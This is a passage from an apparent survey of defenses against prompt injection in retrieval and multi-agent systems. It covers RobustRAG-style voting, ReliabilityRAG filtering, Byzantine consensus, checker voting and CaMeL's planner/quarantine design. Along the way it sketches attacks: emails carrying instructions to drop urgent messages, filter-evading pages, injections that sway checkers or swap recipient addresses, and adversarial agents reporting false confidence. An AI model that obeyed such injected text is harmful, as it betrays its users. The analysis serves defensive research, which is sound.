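Their method represents each group as a vector and looks for the smallest region that contains most of the groups. The certificate limits how far an attacker can move the selected vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. The limit is also loose, with reported averages under attack of 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Two vectors 90 degrees apart already have no measured similarity. In their tests with Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 24% for RobustRAG. However, accuracy under attack was also lower, at 37% compared with 56%.

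### Filtering first, reading together afterward

Another approach uses the isolated runs only to select passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gets a separate answer from each passage and uses a small language model to test every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favor of passages the search engine ranked higher. A final run reads the selected passages together. In the conference example, the five passages that support Lyon form the largest set, so the method discards the three that support Porto.

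If the contradiction test never errs, the method keeps exactly the clean passages as long as they agree with one another and fewer than half of all passages are corrupted. If the test is imperfect, the theorem requires that at most one fifth be corrupted. The chance of selecting a corrupted passage then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided the test's error rates are low enough. With eight clean passages, for example, the test must wrongly find a contradiction in fewer than one in 16 clean pairs. The theorem's guarantee is for sufficiently large numbers of passages, so it may not apply to ten.

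The results are better than RobustRAG's, especially for long answers. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, the average score for written biographies was 80 out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG. When the lowest-ranked of ten passages contained an injection, the scores were 79 and 61.

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 samples of two passages each, favoring higher-ranked passages. With 50 passages and their default weights, the top passage has a 10% chance of selection in each draw, while the bottom one has about 0.06%. An attacker who controls only the bottom passage therefore has about a 2% chance of getting it into at least one sample. An attacker who controls the top passage can expect it to appear in about four.

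The final run has no protection of its own, so one corrupted passage that survives the filter can corrupt the whole answer. The theorem also assumes that corrupted passages usually lead to answers that contradict the clean ones. An attacker could write a page that correctly answers "Lyon" and adds an instruction that takes effect only when other passages are present. That page would pass the contradiction test, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

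Quan and colleagues also filter passages before the model reads them together, but they compare how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model and discard the outliers. This lowered attack success on HotpotQA to between 6% and 11%. Their proof requires most passages to be clean and assumes that poisoned passages produce clearly different states from clean ones. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the separate model.

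None of these voting schemes can establish whether a single email is honest. The invoice is the only document that states what the user owes, so there are no clean copies to outvote it. Separate runs can still stop one email from interfering with another. Dziemian and colleagues' fake marketing email contained an instruction to leave an urgent message out of the assistant's summary. If each email had its own run and ordinary software joined the summaries, the marketing email couldn't keep the urgent message out.

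### Agents that read each other's answers

Agents that discuss a problem can also vote. But agents that read each other's messages are no longer disjoint, because one hostile message can influence every agent that receives it. Protocols for such networks must therefore limit what a message can do after it arrives.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent first answers alone and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then goes through several rounds of the same steps:

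1. It sends its answer to its neighbors in the network and receives theirs.
2. It scores each answer itself and ignores any confidence the sender reports.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to $F$ of the lowest.
4. It revises its answer using the ones that remain.

The method assumes that no agent has more than $F$ unreliable neighbors. The network must also be connected well enough that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F+1$ neighbors outside that group. With $F = 3$, six agents can't satisfy this even if every agent is connected to every other, because when they are split into two groups of three, each agent has only three neighbors outside its group. Seven fully connected agents can, and seven is also $2t+1$ for three faults.

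Under these conditions, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The result can still be wrong, because the scores come from the agent's own judgment and a persuasive wrong answer can score highly.

The main tests used seven agents: four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary. The majority of the non-adversarial agents reached the correct answer on 78% to 79% of 100 mathematics problems, compared with 38% to 49% for an earlier method that relies on reported confidence. With nine agents and 30 problems, the figures were 87% to 90% and 23% to 43%.

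Discussion can also make a group less accurate. In one test, four agents built on GPT-5.6 faced three adversaries on problems from a mathematics competition. The four agents solved every problem before communicating, so a majority vote at that point would have been right every time. After six rounds of discussion, the majority was right 93% of the time, compared with 10% under the earlier method.

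The adversaries always sent a weaker model's answers with a false confidence of 100%. They didn't put instructions in their messages, so the results are weak evidence about prompt injection. An injection could tell the receiving agent to score the message highly, and the protocol depends on that scoring.

The earlier method comes from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that groups of seven agents worked well with six malicious members, far beyond the classical limit of fewer than one third. Each task had only ten questions, which they chose because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. The malicious agents in their first experiment also often answered correctly. On the mathematics questions, the seven agents' average accuracy before any discussion was 63% to 71%, so even if the one honest agent was always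 right, the other six must have been right at least 57% of the time.

In a later experiment, only the one honest agent started with the correct answer, but all seven agents finished with it when every agent could communicate with every other. That version relied on a trusted judge, a classifier trained to estimate from a model's internal states whether its answer was correct. An opponent who fully controlled an agent could send the classifier false data. The result doesn't contradict the $3t+1$ theorem, because an agent can solve a mathematics problem without trusting anyone, whereas a lieutenant in the generals' problem can't work out the commander's order for himself.

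### Repeated checking

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, use votes to reject bad responses. One model generates a response, $n$ checkers judge it separately, and the system accepts it if at least $k$ approve. Otherwise, the model generates a new one. If a share $b$ of the generated responses are bad, the failure rate among accepted responses is

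$$\frac{b\,p_b}{b\,p_b + (1-b)\,p_g},$$

where $p_b$ and $p_g$ are the chances that a bad and a good response get enough approvals.

In the first test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong final answer 62% of the time. A single checker approved 21% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones. With six checkers, the failure rate fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of one unchecked response. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but the formula reproduces its predictions only with three. In a second test, a chatbot had to keep a password secret, and failures fell from 22% to 3.2%.

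The failure rate falls exponentially as the system devotes more resources to checking. By the more cautious of Watts and Sokol's two estimates, it falls to a tenth each time the system uses additional resources equivalent to about 10 unchecked responses in the first test and 13 in the second. It would reach one in a trillion at 109 times the original resource use in the first test and 160 times in the second.

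This depends on the strong assumption that the response with the highest approval rate is safe, which Watts and Sokol acknowledge nobody can fully guarantee. The proof needs this assumption because the checkers are copies of one model with the same instructions. Their votes on a given response are independent only in that each is sampled randomly, and every copy has the same chance of approving it. If some bad response has a higher approval rate than every good one, adding checkers can't solve the problem.

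An attacker would try to break that assumption. Suppose the attacker's text raises the rate at which a checker approves wrong answers from 21% to 80%, above the 73% rate for right answers. If three of six checkers must approve, the failure rate is then about 63%, no better than without checkers. Requiring all six to approve would raise it to 74%.

In the mathematics test, the checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence couldn't influence them directly, but in the password test they read the attack. Keeping hostile text away from the component that makes the decision may matter more than the number of votes.

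### One planner with all the authority

A system can also rely on a single clean route if no other route is allowed to act. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) partly follows this design. It first converts the text into structured claims and lets other agents act only on those, whereas each isolated run in RobustRAG answers directly from raw passages. The conversion removes the attacker's wording, but a claim can still be false.

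*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which separates planning from reading more strictly. A planner model receives the user's request but never the contents of emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. A second, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes values between the steps.

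If the user asks for a summary of the invoice, the program fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarize it and displays the result. The injected instruction may take over the quarantined model completely, but the planner finished the program before the email was opened and included no payment step, so the 900 dollars stay in the account.

Fixing the steps in advance isn't enough when an attacker can change the values those steps use. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in a file of meeting notes. The program correctly contains one step that sends the document, but an injection in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

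CaMeL therefore attaches a label to every value that records where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. If an address comes from the meeting notes, it keeps that origin when the program copies it or joins it to other text. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow the assistant to send a document only to people who already have permission to read it, and otherwise block the step or ask the user. In a stricter mode, a value also inherits labels from any condition that determined whether the program computed it. If untrusted text influences a choice between two trusted values, the result then carries the untrusted text's label too.

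These labels serve the same purpose as signatures in the theory of faulty networks. The attacker can write anything in an email, including a claim that it came from the user, but can't change the label because the software keeps it outside the text. One clean route is enough for choosing the steps because contaminated routes can't add steps.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and typically needed nearly three times as many tokens. Its guarantees are only as good as its policies, which someone has to write for each tool. If the policies often require the user's approval, the user may start approving everything.

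The guarantee is also limited to the assistant's actions and doesn't ensure that its reports are true. An injection can still make the quarantined model write a false summary or leave out a deadline, and the user may then act on the faulty report. Some information can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page once for each item in a private list, the page's owner can learn the list's length by counting the visits.

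The hardest tasks for this design are those whose instructions are in the untrusted text. For example, AgentDojo includes a request to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The planner can't write the program without knowing those tasks, but reading the email would expose it to untrusted text. A label can show whose email the instructions came from, but not whether the user would want each one carried out.

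A designer can let the quarantined model choose from a short list of actions. For example, the planner could write a program that permits four actions, such as adding a meeting to the calendar or drafting a reply, and the quarantined model would choose one after reading the email. An attacker could then trigger the wrong action, but only one of those four. The values for that action, such as the time of the meeting, would still need their own checks. If the user wants the assistant to do whatever the email asks, the planner can't list the actions in advance, so the user has to approve the steps or trust the sender.
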